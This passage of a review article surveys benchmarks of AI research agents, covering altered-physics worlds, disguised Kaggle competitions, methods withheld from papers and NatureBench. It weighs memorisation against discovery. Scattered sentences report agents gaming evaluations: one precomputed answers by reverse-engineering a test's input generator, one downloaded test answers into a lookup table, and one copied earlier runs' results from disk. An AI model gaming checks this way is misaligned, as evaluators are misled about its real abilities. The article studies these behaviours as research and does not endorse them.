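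Astra's predictions were within tolerance for 95 percent of the altered classical laws, but it wrote the exact formula in only 1.7 percent of runs. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials instead of reasoning from physical ideas. A polynomial can match noise-free measurements very closely over a limited range without revealing why the quantities are related, and it may fail badly outside that range.

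The exact-match rule is also very strict. Even when the task supplied the formula for an original classical law and Astra ran its own experiments, only 80 percent of its answers matched exactly, though all of them predicted correctly. Some answers must therefore fail for reasons other than not finding the law. The rule's strictness can't account for a score of 1.7 percent, but it makes the second number in each cell a poor measure of how often Astra understood the relation.

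Astra also needed many experiments, which would matter in a real laboratory, where each one takes time and money. Its successful runs on the altered recent laws mostly took between 9 and 64 steps, and some took more than 256. When it chose its own experiments, it solved 30.6 percent of these tasks within eight steps, compared with 65.3 percent when it was given eight preset observations. This comparison is slightly biased against self-chosen experiments, because it counts runs that were still collecting data as unsolved.

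### Slipping back into ordinary physics

A model can accept that a world has different physical laws and still use ordinary physics partway through a calculation. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. The models received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and did not choose experiments. They had to infer the rules, write them in a usable form, make predictions and then review their own work. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts in three worlds.

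In one world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. Another follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in each world. In the first, Gemini reintroduced Newton's law in four of its five attempts.

These pass rates understate what the models worked out. In the same world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts but failed three of them because its list of rules was redundant or badly organized. The task also banned a list of words, and naming a banned concept counted as using it, even if the model named it only to reject it.

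The most revealing errors came in the third world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent per second. None of the 15 attempts passed. Of the 60 numerical predictions, 37 were correct and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The most common mistake was to apply the 1 percent loss to energy and calculate everything else from that. For example, if a weight on a spring starts with swings of 10 cm, its swings should shrink to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. A model making this mistake would predict 6.1 cm, because a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing size.

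The models identified that things shrink in this world but still used a familiar formula in the arithmetic. When they reviewed attempts that contained a mistake, they wrongly reported none at least two-thirds of the time in every world.

### Recalling a formula and finding a new term

Testing what a model remembers before it sees any data measures retrieval more directly. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 118 problems in six scientific disciplines. The researchers described only the input and output variables of each problem and asked fourteen models for the best published formula. All fourteen recalled it for 11 problems, and none did for 46.

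For each problem, the models then investigated a parallel world whose hidden law was a published formula with a new structural change, such as an extra term. They ran their own experiments on a simulator, whose noise Huang and colleagues based on the scatter in the real data.

Remembering the published formula helped models find that part of the hidden law. On average, they recovered at least the published form in 92 percent of the cases where every model could recall the formula and 61 percent of those where none could. But recall made no difference to finding the complete law, including the new part. Models did this 12 to 13 percent of the time, whether all, some or none of them had recalled the formula. For the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, every model recovered the published formula, but none found what had changed.

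This is some of the best evidence that retrieval and discovery can be separated within a single task. It isn't a controlled experiment, because well-known formulas may differ from obscure ones in other ways, including how hard it is to detect a change to them. Also, a model that fails to recall a formula from a list of variables may still have learned it, and might recall it after seeing the data.

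Results also varied widely between models. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 percent of the worlds, and in 39 percent of the worlds whose published formula no model had recalled, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered a complete law. A language model graded the answers, but its grades agreed with those of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

In the other half of the study, the models tried to improve on published formulas using real data. GPT-6 averaged 51.3 on a scale where the best published formula scores 50. It beat the published formula on 59 percent of the problems where no model could recall that formula. But a formula can fit the data better and still get the physics wrong. On one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

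Models also had trouble recognizing their best ideas. When GPT-5.4-mini chose among five of its own finished laws, 60 percent of the time another candidate was at least as good on both fit and scientific validity and better on one of them. A model that passes a *DiscoverPhysics* world once in five attempts may therefore not select the successful attempt. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 lost much less from poor selection in a related test, which compared the law they submitted with the best-fitting law they tried during the run.

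### Familiar variations and clean data

Altering a law prevents a model from simply recalling the textbook version, but the model may still remember variations that physicists have studied. In one *DiscoverPhysics* world, gravity weakens as $1/r$. Opus 4.7 explained this as the genuine two-dimensional version of Newtonian gravity and gave the standard factor of 1/2π. It had to recognize that the data fitted this theory, but it didn't have to invent it. Other worlds use ideas with a long history in physics, including extra dimensions, an expanding universe and the luminiferous ether. Wiemann and colleagues concede that their worlds are curated rather than genuinely novel.

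The same concern applies to the parallel worlds of Huang and colleagues. For one world, they suggest changing a published formula for ground shaking by adding a term for anelastic attenuation, the energy that seismic waves lose as they travel through rock. Seismologists already use such terms, so a model whose training data included them could propose the term and check whether it fits.

As with the Brainfuck generators, a success that relies on known ideas still has value, because researchers rely on them too. The models' failure to think of invisible matter also shows that a model can know an idea and still not apply it. But success in these worlds is only weak evidence that a model could come up with an idea physicists don't already have.

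Altering formulas in only a few ways also makes a benchmark easier to train for. *SCIGAME* uses a limited set of changes, modeled on NewtonBench's, so a developer could train a model to try those first. Wiemann and colleagues think training on worlds like theirs would probably raise scores, but caution that the skill might not carry over to other scientific work. They keep 11 of their 22 worlds private.

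The data are also cleaner than most real data. *SCIGAME* rounds values to the instrument's precision but adds no random noise, which Zhao and colleagues list among its limitations. *DiscoverPhysics* adds noise to the positions but has no faulty instruments. In its ether world, though, Opus 4.7's explanations stayed good even with 50 percent noise. In one of these runs, it noticed that identical experiments gave very different positions, and planned longer measurements and repeated trials to average out the errors. Huang and colleagues' parallel worlds come closer to real measurements, but the team reduced the noise wherever it would have hidden the law.

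None of these studies reports scores for people in the same worlds, so it is hard to say whether missing a hidden type of particle within 16 rounds is a weakness of language models or whether most physicists would miss it too.

### Exploring without a task

Even in *DiscoverPhysics*, the agent knows that there is a law to find and it may be unusual. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) removes this help. Its framework, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and tells it only to explore freely and report what it learns. The model can push, throw and hold objects, and it can build its own instruments. One of the 15 rooms follows ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. A discovery counts only if the report states the law correctly and the recorded experiments support all of its claims.

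GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7 percent of its runs in the altered rooms, apparently 7 of 42. The other eleven models made none. In one room, an invisible force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object pauses the force for ten units of time. Astra was about to test a collision when it saw the red ball start moving by itself. It postponed the test, measured the delay and found that pushing the blue ball also restarted the pause. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw similar motion resume but continued with its original plan.

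Models also reported laws that didn't exist. In the ordinary room, Yang and colleagues' judge rejected 36.1 percent of the reports for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek Flash concluded that a decorative gray tile reduced friction because a ball traveled farther on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

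The contrast between Astra and the other models depends heavily on how the judge assessed evidence. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7 percent of its runs, close to Astra's 19.0 percent, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. Seven of the twelve models scored zero on that check, while Astra scored 97.6 percent. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is an OpenAI model, as are Astra and the model with the next-best score. No people checked the judge's decisions, so the study can't rule out bias. Astra may also have written more careful reports, and because the check penalizes any unsupported claim, a model that reports more findings is more likely to be penalized.

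When Yang and colleagues told Astra to find altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6 percent and it used fewer turns. It still missed most of the laws, so noticing that something was strange was not its only difficulty. Removing its ability to build instruments cut the rate from 16.7 to 4.8 percent. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns made no difference, because Astra stopped after about 40 turns in either case, sometimes with questions still open.

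## How much do AI research agents rely on remembered methods?

Machine-learning papers, code and winning competition entries are mostly public, so an agent that does well on a machine-learning task may have memorized a solution to that task. It may instead have adapted general methods it knew, as human engineers usually do. The difference matters because an agent that only recites solutions will fail on a new problem.

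Tests on existing benchmarks have found little sign that agents rely heavily on memorized answers, but most of these tests could have missed a moderate effect. The evidence that agents mostly adapt established methods is stronger.

### Disguised Kaggle competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. An agent gets a competition's description and data and has 24 hours to produce predictions. It wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard. Winners often explain their methods on the site, so a model's training data may include those explanations.

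The researchers rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand to test whether GPT-4o depended on recognizing the competitions. They removed each competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't strictly need. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5 percent of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4 percent with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from about −2.2 to 2.4 points, and a true loss of a quarter of GPT-4o's medals would still fit these results.

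Chan and colleagues measured how familiar each competition was to GPT-4o's base model, using the average probability the model gave to each token on the competition's main page and in its five most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did no better on the more familiar competitions. They also ran a plagiarism detector that compared the medal-winning code with popular public solutions and found no copying.

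These checks can detect an agent that recognizes a competition and reproduces its winning entry, but not one that remembers how such competitions are usually won. A disguised competition is a perturbed task, so a remembered method still works. If the task is to identify plant diseases in photographs, an agent can adapt an existing image model and average the predictions of several versions without recognizing the competition. It may have learned this method from winners' posts, and it can use it equally well whether or not the competition is disguised. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the reuse of high-level strategies is hard to detect.

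An agent might also recognize a competition from its data. Given the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset, GPT-4's base model could reproduce several more.

GPT-4o is more than two years old, and Chan and colleagues made no guarantees about later models. A newer model that has memorized more of Kaggle could show a gap even though GPT-4o did not.

### Does more search mean more recall?

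Later agents win far more medals, partly because they try many more solutions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Meta that runs eight workers in parallel. The agent keeps a collection of candidate solutions and repeatedly modifies or combines the better ones. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30 of the Kaggle competitions, it won medals in 72.2 percent of attempts after 24 hours and 76.7 percent after 72 hours.

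Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that extra search may simply raise the chance of recalling a public solution. If one attempt in 50 draws on a remembered winning entry, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of recalling one at least once. The search will then keep that entry because it scores well. Scores that rise with computing power therefore don't show that an agent is having new ideas.

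One of the team's experiments bears on this warning, although they designed it to test something else. They had the eight workers start each attempt without seeing earlier solutions. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, this version ranked above about 64 percent of human entrants after 24 hours and 65 percent after 72, while the full agent rose from about 72 to 76 percent. Independent attempts had apparently found nearly everything that a single attempt could recall or work out, so the full agent's further gains must have come from building on earlier attempts. This suggests that the gains didn't come from recalling complete winning entries, but the agent could still have remembered parts of those entries separately and combined them over several rounds.

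In a competition about magnetic interactions between atoms, the agent started with SchNet, a published type of neural network for molecules. When it had the network also predict a second quantity, the agent's score fell. The agent noticed that training had taken only 15 minutes of a nine-hour limit and that the network was still improving. It kept the idea and trained a larger network for longer, and later versions reached the gold-medal standard. This is a hand-picked success, but it shows an agent using familiar components and still revising its plan in response to its results.

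### Findings from before and after the cutoff

Dates allow a more direct test for memorized answers. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rediscover the main findings of 30 papers on how language models behave. The agent receives a research question and the datasets, but not the original experimental design or conclusion. One question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long prompt. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest in the middle.

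A judge model splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into individual claims and compares them. The resulting F1 score, from 0 to 100, is high only if the agent makes most of the published claims and few others. When people checked a subset of the judge's work, its decisions agreed well with theirs.

The team compared findings published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. They also sorted the tasks by difficulty, in case the older ones were easier. These are the average F1 scores for two models in the same harness:

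| Model and difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, easy | 58.9 (2 tasks) | 42.1 (5 tasks) |
| o4-mini, medium | 31.9 (5 tasks) | 33.6 (8 tasks) |
| o4-mini, hard | 15.4 (2 tasks) | 24.8 (8 tasks) |
| GPT-5, easy | 62.3 (6 tasks) | 61.6 (1 task) |
| GPT-5, medium | 44.5 (7 tasks) | 23.1 (6 tasks) |
| GPT-5, hard | 22.6 (5 tasks) | 31.0 (5 tasks) |

Neither model did consistently better on the older findings, and on the hard tasks both did better on the newer ones. Across all tasks, GPT-5 scored about 15 points higher on older findings, partly because six of the seven easy tasks predate its cutoff. Comparing tasks within each difficulty level, and weighting the levels by their number of tasks, cut this gap to about 7 points. The same calculation for o4-mini gave a gap of almost zero.

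GPT-5's remaining 7 points come from the medium tasks, where it scored 21 points higher on the older findings. Scores varied so much between tasks that the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance. But the comparison is too small to rule out a substantial benefit from memory, and some of the averages are based on only one or two tasks.

The cutoff dates add more uncertainty because they are approximate and developers don't reveal exactly what their models trained on. A model may not have trained on a paper published before its cutoff, or may have trained on an early version of a paper published after it. Either case puts tasks in the wrong group, which makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) rates date-based tests above ordinary rediscovery, but cautions that indirect contamination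 remains possible.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the task makes memory less useful, because an agent still has to write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. This requirement helps, but an agent that remembers the finding knows what result to look for and could report it whatever its experiment showed.

Depending on the agent, 42 to 71 percent of the incorrect claims contradicted the published finding, which an agent reciting that finding would not do. One of the papers studied racial bias in medical predictions by removing every racial cue from patients' notes, then adding a single racial label to otherwise identical notes. All four agents tested skipped the first step, so other cues remained in the notes, and two of the agents scored zero. The agents used a simpler design that didn't isolate the effect of race, so they evidently weren't copying the paper's.

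Successes are harder to interpret. The highest score on any task was 91.7, on the question about the position of information in a prompt. The answer to that question is famous among AI researchers, but the experiment is also simple to design, so the score may reflect memory or just an easy task.

These runs all took place around August 2025, so they are weak evidence of how much current models remember. Even a large and precise version of this test would detect only memorized findings. An agent can often arrive at a finding made after its training cutoff by running a standard experiment that was already in use before then.

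### Proposals that differ from the published solution

Another approach is to inspect what models propose. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One language model rewrote each abstract as a problem statement that left out the solution. Another proposed a method in three to five sentences and revised it in response to criticism, without searching the internet. A judge model then scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on how well it solved the problem and, separately, on how closely it matched the published method.

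The best solver, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70 to 79 percent of the problems, depending on the setup, and rediscovered the published method on 14 to 19 percent. Mishra and colleagues take this combination as evidence that models are solving the problems and not just recalling solutions.

The low rediscovery rate doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers chose models whose knowledge cutoffs came before the conference's submission deadline, so the models could have memorized few of the published methods. A model that always reproduces an older method from memory would also rarely match the new papers.

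The rate also depends on a strict definition of rediscovery, which required a score of 5. A proposal that captured the paper's main idea with minor variations scored 4, so the share of proposals with essentially the same idea could be well above 19 percent.

Three of the study's own examples show how little a match or mismatch reveals about memory:

- One problem was to make graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects, better at judging their own uncertainty. The published method borrowed ideas from neuroscience. Two models proposed established statistical techniques instead, which were sound but conventional.
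- Another was to speed up AI agents without changing their behavior. The published method adapted a trick from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before knowing whether they will need them. The models suggested storing earlier results and compiling the agent's code.
- A third was to build a memory system for data arranged in hierarchies. Both models proposed moving an existing type of memory network into hyperbolic geometry, a curved space that suits branching structures. The published paper had done the same.

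In the first two cases, the models failed to match the paper because they used familiar methods. In the third, they matched it. If the paper was new to them, they must have worked out the combination themselves, which would make the match better evidence of research ability than the two mismatches.

The judgments of quality are also uncertain. Mishra and colleagues used two judge models, and with one of them GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose to between 82 and 88 percent. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which judge produced which results. One judge was GPT-OSS-120B, so in one set of results it graded its own proposals.

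The team also asked 20 AI researchers to compare models' proposals with published solutions to problems from ICLR 2026, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, the researchers preferred the models' proposals 73.5 percent of the time for solving the problem and 65.2 percent for originality. But they often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.16 for solving the problem and 0.28 for originality. In a smaller blind comparison, the team members were the judges, and they preferred the published abstracts in 17 of 18 decided cases.

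Such disagreement is common. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) notes that even experts find it hard to judge the novelty of a whole proposal. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, reports that language models agree with expert reviewers about novelty less than other people do. Nobody implemented the AInstein proposals, so a "success" means only that a method sounded convincing.

### Novel ideas in working code

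*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions that agents had built and tested. Seven models attempted 36 tasks, such as speeding up a text search program, writing fast code for graphics chips and training a small model to solve visual math problems. Each model made three attempts at each task, with 2 to 12 hours per attempt. The researchers took each model's highest-scoring attempt at each task, which gave them 252 solutions.

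Claude Opus 4.8 read the code changes and the agent's experiment notes, then put each solution into one of eight categories. A solution counted as novel only if a competent practitioner would not recognize its main idea as a known technique for the task. The researchers reviewed every solution Opus marked as novel and kept the label for three, or 1.2 percent of all solutions. The largest category, with 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Another 16 exploited weaknesses in the test. In one of these, the agent worked out how the test generated its supposedly random inputs, then computed every answer in advance.

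Even the three novel solutions used familiar components in unexpected ways. For example, to predict the next frame of a video, Kimi K2.7 Code estimated how things were moving, shifted the previous frame accordingly and corrected the remaining errors. Video compression has used a similar idea for decades, so a stricter reviewer might not have counted this solution as novel either.

The count of three is more likely to be too low than too high. The researchers told Opus to choose a familiar category whenever it was unsure, and people rechecked only the solutions Opus had marked as novel, so nobody knows how many novel ideas it missed. Analyzing only the best of three attempts may also have excluded unusual approaches that scored lower.

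The tasks gave agents little reason to be original. The standard way to speed up a text search, which an expert would also use, is to build an index of which documents contain each word. The scoring rewarded speed, not novelty. The review covered only the models' solutions, so it doesn't show how often human experts would have produced something novel on the same tasks. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion about novelty to optimization work of this kind. A task that withholds or bans the standard method would push an agent harder to find another.

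### Why both results can be true

One study found that models usually propose something other than the published solution, and the other found that agents almost never produce a novel one. The results are compatible because the two studies classified familiar ideas differently:

| | AInstein | Beyond Final Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Material judged | Short written proposals | Working code |
| Point of comparison | One published solution per problem | All techniques that practitioners would recognize |
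| A familiar method that the paper didn't use | Counts as different | Counts as not novel |
| Borderline cases | Count as different | Count as not novel |
| Main result | 14–19% matched the published solution | 1.2% were novel |

The conventional proposal for graph neural networks, for example, counts as an alternative in the first study because it differs from the published method, but it would count as a known technique under the second study's rules. The two studies do conflict on one point of interpretation. Mishra and colleagues describe most of the valid proposals as novel alternatives, but their data show only that the proposals differed from one paper, not that they were new to the field. Li and colleagues provide better evidence on whether agents invent methods, at least for optimization tasks, because they compared each solution with the established techniques.

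A separate audit by Hambardzumyan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their agent beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks. When the team read the code, they found six of these results clean and had concerns about the other five, such as test data in the agent's training material. The six clean solutions mostly combined existing types of neural network and averaged their predictions. The researchers compare this to how people win Kaggle competitions and don't consider it a fundamental advance.

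In one of the other five, the agent downloaded a dataset's test answers from the internet and put them in a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. The researchers found this by reading the code. Disguising the description or choosing a later publication date would not reliably reveal this kind of retrieval, because the agent searched for the answers instead of remembering them.

### What agents learn from their own experiments

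An agent that starts with a known method may still need research ability to improve on it. Li and colleagues tested this by interrupting agents about halfway through a task. They let one copy continue normally and had another continue from the same code but without its conversation history, notes or code comments. They then compared how the next version from each copy scored on a scale from 0 to 1.

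Six of the seven models did better on average when they kept the history of their own experiments, by between 0.04 and 0.15. Kimi K2.7 Code did slightly worse. If the agents had only been applying remembered methods, losing this history should have made little difference. Of the six that improved, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, benefited least because it could often find a good next step without its history.

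Some of the benefit doesn't reflect insight, because some agents just kept settings they had already tuned or code that would have taken a long time to rewrite. But in a task about sorting numbers quickly, GPT-5.5 had tried a textbook method, found that it scored poorly and moved on to a better idea. The copy without its history went straight back to the textbook method. GPT-5.5 first chose the method it remembered, and it needed the results of its own experiments to abandon it.

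## Do AI research agents find new methods when known ones are withheld or banned?

Before an agent starts work, researchers can forbid a familiar method or delete it from the files the agent receives. Agents then occasionally find something better than the published method, but far more often they switch to another familiar method or fail to get any method working properly.

The evidence on bans comes from short programming exercises, while the evidence on withheld methods comes from real research problems.

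### Banning what the model just used

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, built a set of problems called NeoCoder, in which each ban targets a technique that a model has just used. They took 199 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, all from its easiest level, and repeated four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a program to solve the problem.
2. In a fresh conversation, GPT-4 reads the program and lists its techniques, choosing from a menu of 34 that includes loops, recursion and sorting.
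3. The software picks one of these techniques at random, skipping any it has already banned, and adds the new ban to the problem.
4. GPT-4 tries again under the longer list of bans.

This continues for up to five rounds. Other models then get the same problems with the same bans. A solution counts only if it passes the tests and GPT-4 finds no banned technique in it.

In one of the problems, the solver gets an even number of integers, has to pair them up as points on a plane, and must find the shortest route through all the points, moving only horizontally and vertically. The trick is to sort the numbers, then use the smaller half as horizontal coordinates and the larger half as vertical ones. Given 2, 9, 4 and 12, this produces the points (2, 9) and (4, 12), which are 5 units apart. Pairing 2 with 4 and 9 with 12 would put the points 15 units apart. With the numbers in a list `a` and `n`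 points to make, the heart of the program is short:

```
a.sort()
for i in range(n):
    print(a[i], a[n + i])
```

The first ban is on `for` loops. A `while` loop does the same job:

```
a.sort()
i = 0
while i < n:
    print(a[i], a[n + i])
    i += 1
```

The second ban is on `if` statements. GPT-4's second attempt must have contained one, but the program above doesn't, so it is still allowed. After two bans, the solver has in effect changed one line of punctuation and kept the same idea. The third ban removes `while` loops, which recursion can replace. Only the fourth, on sorting, restricts the method itself. Even then, a program could still sort the numbers by putting them in a heap, a structure that always returns the smallest item first, and reading them out in order.

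Without bans, GPT-4 solved about 16 percent of the problems. These are its results with them:

| Bans | Correct | Obeyed every ban | Correct and obeyed every ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 46.0% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 26.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 0% |

Much of the decline comes from GPT-4 violating the bans. With three bans in force, more than two-thirds of its correct programs broke at least one. These violations are failures to follow instructions and provide little evidence about whether GPT-4 could have found another approach. The counts are also very small, since 1.6 percent is about three problems.

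Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is less creative than humans, but their comparison is biased against GPT-4. They collected 30 correct human programs per problem and counted how many avoided the banned techniques, although nobody had asked the programmers to avoid them. Because all the human programs were correct, the human score starts at 100 percent, while GPT-4's score includes its failed attempts.

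They also measured how often GPT-4 used techniques that appear in none of the human programs. This share rose from 4.5 percent without bans to 15.3 percent with five, which they take as a sign that models look for more creative solutions under unusual conditions. But banning common techniques pushes any solver towards uncommon ones. The measure also includes programs that don't work, and GPT-4 produced no valid solutions with five bans.

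The NeoCoder runs date from December 2023 to April 2024. A model that solves 16 percent of the easiest Codeforces problems is far behind current models, so NeoCoder's procedure is now more useful than its scores.

### Bans aimed at the algorithm

NeoCoder does not check whether a problem is still solvable after a ban. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added such a check. One model reads the latest solution and writes a ban on specific choices in it, such as an operator, a type of loop or a whole algorithm. A second model gets a few attempts to revise the solution, with feedback from the tests and from a judge model that looks for violations. If it succeeds, the ban stays and the process moves on to a harder one; otherwise the process stops. This produced 551 tasks from 196 starting problems.

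The check keeps a ban only if GPT-4.1, the model building the benchmark, found a way around it. The drawback is that the benchmark can't include tasks that need an idea GPT-4.1 couldn't come up with.

Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, solved fewer than 60 percent of the tasks on its first attempt. Wang and colleagues don't give scores for the same problems without the bans, so it is unclear how much the bans add to the difficulty. They had also removed every problem that GPT-4 solved in all five attempts.

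Letting models reason at length clearly improved their results on these tasks, but made almost no difference on a companion set that asks for a program merging ideas from two areas of computing. Larger Qwen2.5 models solved more tasks, but their programs differed no more, and sometimes less, from the ordinary solution. These results fit the idea that a ban forces a model to search for an alternative, and that larger models have a stronger tendency to produce standard answers. Reasoning could also have helped simply by making models follow the rules more reliably.

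The two solutions that Wang and colleagues present as examples of creativity make the scores harder to trust. In the first, the task is to print a table converting Fahrenheit to Celsius without loops and without the usual formula "or any direct equivalent". Qwen2.5 72B replaced the factor 5/9 with 1/3 + 2/9, which is the same number, and replaced the loop with a function that calls itself. The new factor is a direct equivalent, and the judge model's instructions give recursion that mimics a loop as an example of breaking a ban on loops. The solution still received a high novelty score because the benchmark measures novelty by how different the code looks from an ordinary solution.

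The second example asks how many hamburgers someone can make from a stock of ingredients and a budget for buying more. The usual method is binary search, which guesses a number, works out the cost, and keeps halving the range of possible answers. With binary search banned, the featured program adds the number of hamburgers the stock allows to the number the budget would buy at full price. It treats the total as an upper limit and is meant to step down from there until the cost fits the budget.

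That sum is a lower limit, because leftover ingredients make further hamburgers cheaper. Suppose each hamburger needs one bread roll and one sausage, each ingredient costs 1, the stock is ten rolls and no sausages, and the budget is 5. The budget buys five sausages, enough for five hamburgers. The published program calculates 0 + 2 = 2, confirms that two hamburgers are affordable and returns 2. The step-down search, the supposedly creative part, never runs for any input.

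Two examples aren't enough to discredit a set of 551 tasks. Three annotators judged 89.1 percent of a sample of the tasks valid, and when the judge model labelled solutions as compliant or not, 94 percent of its positive labels were correct. But a ban doesn't test for new methods if an agent can satisfy it by rewriting a fraction, and a novelty score based on how the code looks doesn't test for them either.

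### Removing the method from a research paper

Withholding a method avoids the problem of enforcing a ban, since there is no rule to break. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers from leading 2025 conferences on machine learning and language processing and deleted the code for each paper's proposed method. They kept the data, the scoring scripts and the baselines, which are the older methods each paper had compared with its own. When they put a deleted method back, it scored about what its paper had reported, so each setup has at least one good solution.

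The agent could read the literature and search the web. To hide the answer, the team applied an October 2024 cutoff to web results and blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

An agent running GPT-5 did three runs on each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs. The agent had the baseline's code from the start, so in the other 14 it would have done at least as well by running that code unchanged. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results.

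The successful run was on explaining time-series predictions, which means identifying which moments in a sequence of measurements led a model to its answer. The agent scored each moment by how much it separated the predicted answer from the alternatives, averaged over noisy copies of the input, and smoothed the result over time. Averaging over noisy copies is an established technique called SmoothGrad. Garikaparthi and colleagues consider the agent's method novel and say that it surpassed the published one. It did so on one of the task's two main measures, scoring 0.589 against the published method's 0.463. On the other, it scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573).

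The failures are more informative about what agents do when the best method is missing. One task was continual learning, which means teaching a model new categories without making it forget the old ones. The published method trains small add-on matrices and treats the direction of each update separately from its size. In more than 20 runs, the agents always proposed combining the add-on matrices with a penalty for changing the weights that had mattered most for earlier categories. They called this SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA, with little change to the method.

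The other tasks followed a similar pattern. Every method for matching images with text relied on making the model's predictions more confident. To help a language model read materials science, the original researchers collected thousands of documents and built a new dataset, while the agents wrote rules to keep chemical names from being split.

The task descriptions left the approach open and encouraged agents to look in the literature for ideas, but the agents rarely did. Garikaparthi and colleagues suspect that the baseline code often led agents to follow its approach. If so, leaving the baselines in place weakens the test, because an agent can score respectably by making small changes to them.

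Many runs never tested an idea properly. In one, the training had crashed and its log had stopped updating at 12:57. A Claude Code agent checked the log, then looked at least six more times that evening. It noticed that the timestamp was stuck but decided that the computer was probably slow to write the file. During early testing, another Claude Code agent couldn't produce some data it needed, so it searched the disk, found the results of previous runs and copied them. The team blocked access to those results before the final runs, but the incident shows that withholding a method requires hiding other agents' work as well as the original paper.

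### Ninety problems from the natural sciences

Five tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 90 papers from Nature's family of journals, in fields such as protein biology, drug design and physics. An agent gets the data and a description of the problem but not the paper's method. It has four hours, usually a single graphics chip, and no web search.

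The score is the relative difference between the agent's result $m$ and the published one $m_{\text{pub}}$:

$$g = \frac{m - m_{\text{pub}}}{|m_{\text{pub}}|}$$

The sign flips for measures where lower is better. An agent matches the paper if $g$ is at least 0 and clearly beats it if $g$ is above 0.1, which means an improvement of more than 10 percent.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results of the twelve models. It matched the published result on 47.8 percent of the tasks and clearly beat it on 17.8 percent, or 16 of the 90. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each beat the published result on 15.6 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 14.4 percent.

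The 17.8 percent figure is probably too high in one respect, and too low in another because some published results can't be improved by 10 percent. If a paper reports 95 percent accuracy, for example, a 10 percent improvement would put the result above 100 percent. This may explain the results on the five relational reasoning tasks, where most models matched three of the published results and none clearly beat any.

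On the other hand, agents could submit as often as they liked and saw their exact score on the test data each time, so they could keep whichever version happened to score best. Human researchers are not supposed to do this. A judge model checked for outright cheating and threw out 13 of GPT-5.5's submissions, but the rules allowed trial and error against the test data.

The team also examined how ten of the models matched published results. In 45.5 percent of the successful runs, the agent turned the scientific problem into a standard prediction task, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Tuning, general engineering and larger or pretrained models accounted for another 37.2 percent. Only 8.3 percent of the successful runs used an alternative based on reasoning about the science, and 9.0 percent used a method close to the paper's.

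The review of working code in the previous section likewise found very few novel solutions. Withholding the published method made agents use a different one, but it was usually more generic, and it often worked well enough. Matching a specialized method from a Nature journal with a standard prediction model is a useful result, and it may reflect the limits of the specialized method as much as the agent's ability.

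Some of the successes could also involve memory. Of the 90 papers, 56 appeared before 2025, so they may have been in the training data of models released in 2026. One of the team's quality checks suggests that this mattered less than expected. When given the original paper and told to reproduce its method, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5 percent of the published result, or better, on 30 tasks. Without the paper, it had fully matched the result on 33. If having the whole paper didn't help, a vague memory of it is unlikely to have helped much. The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent that only remembers a method is free to use something easier.

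### The NanoGPT speedrun

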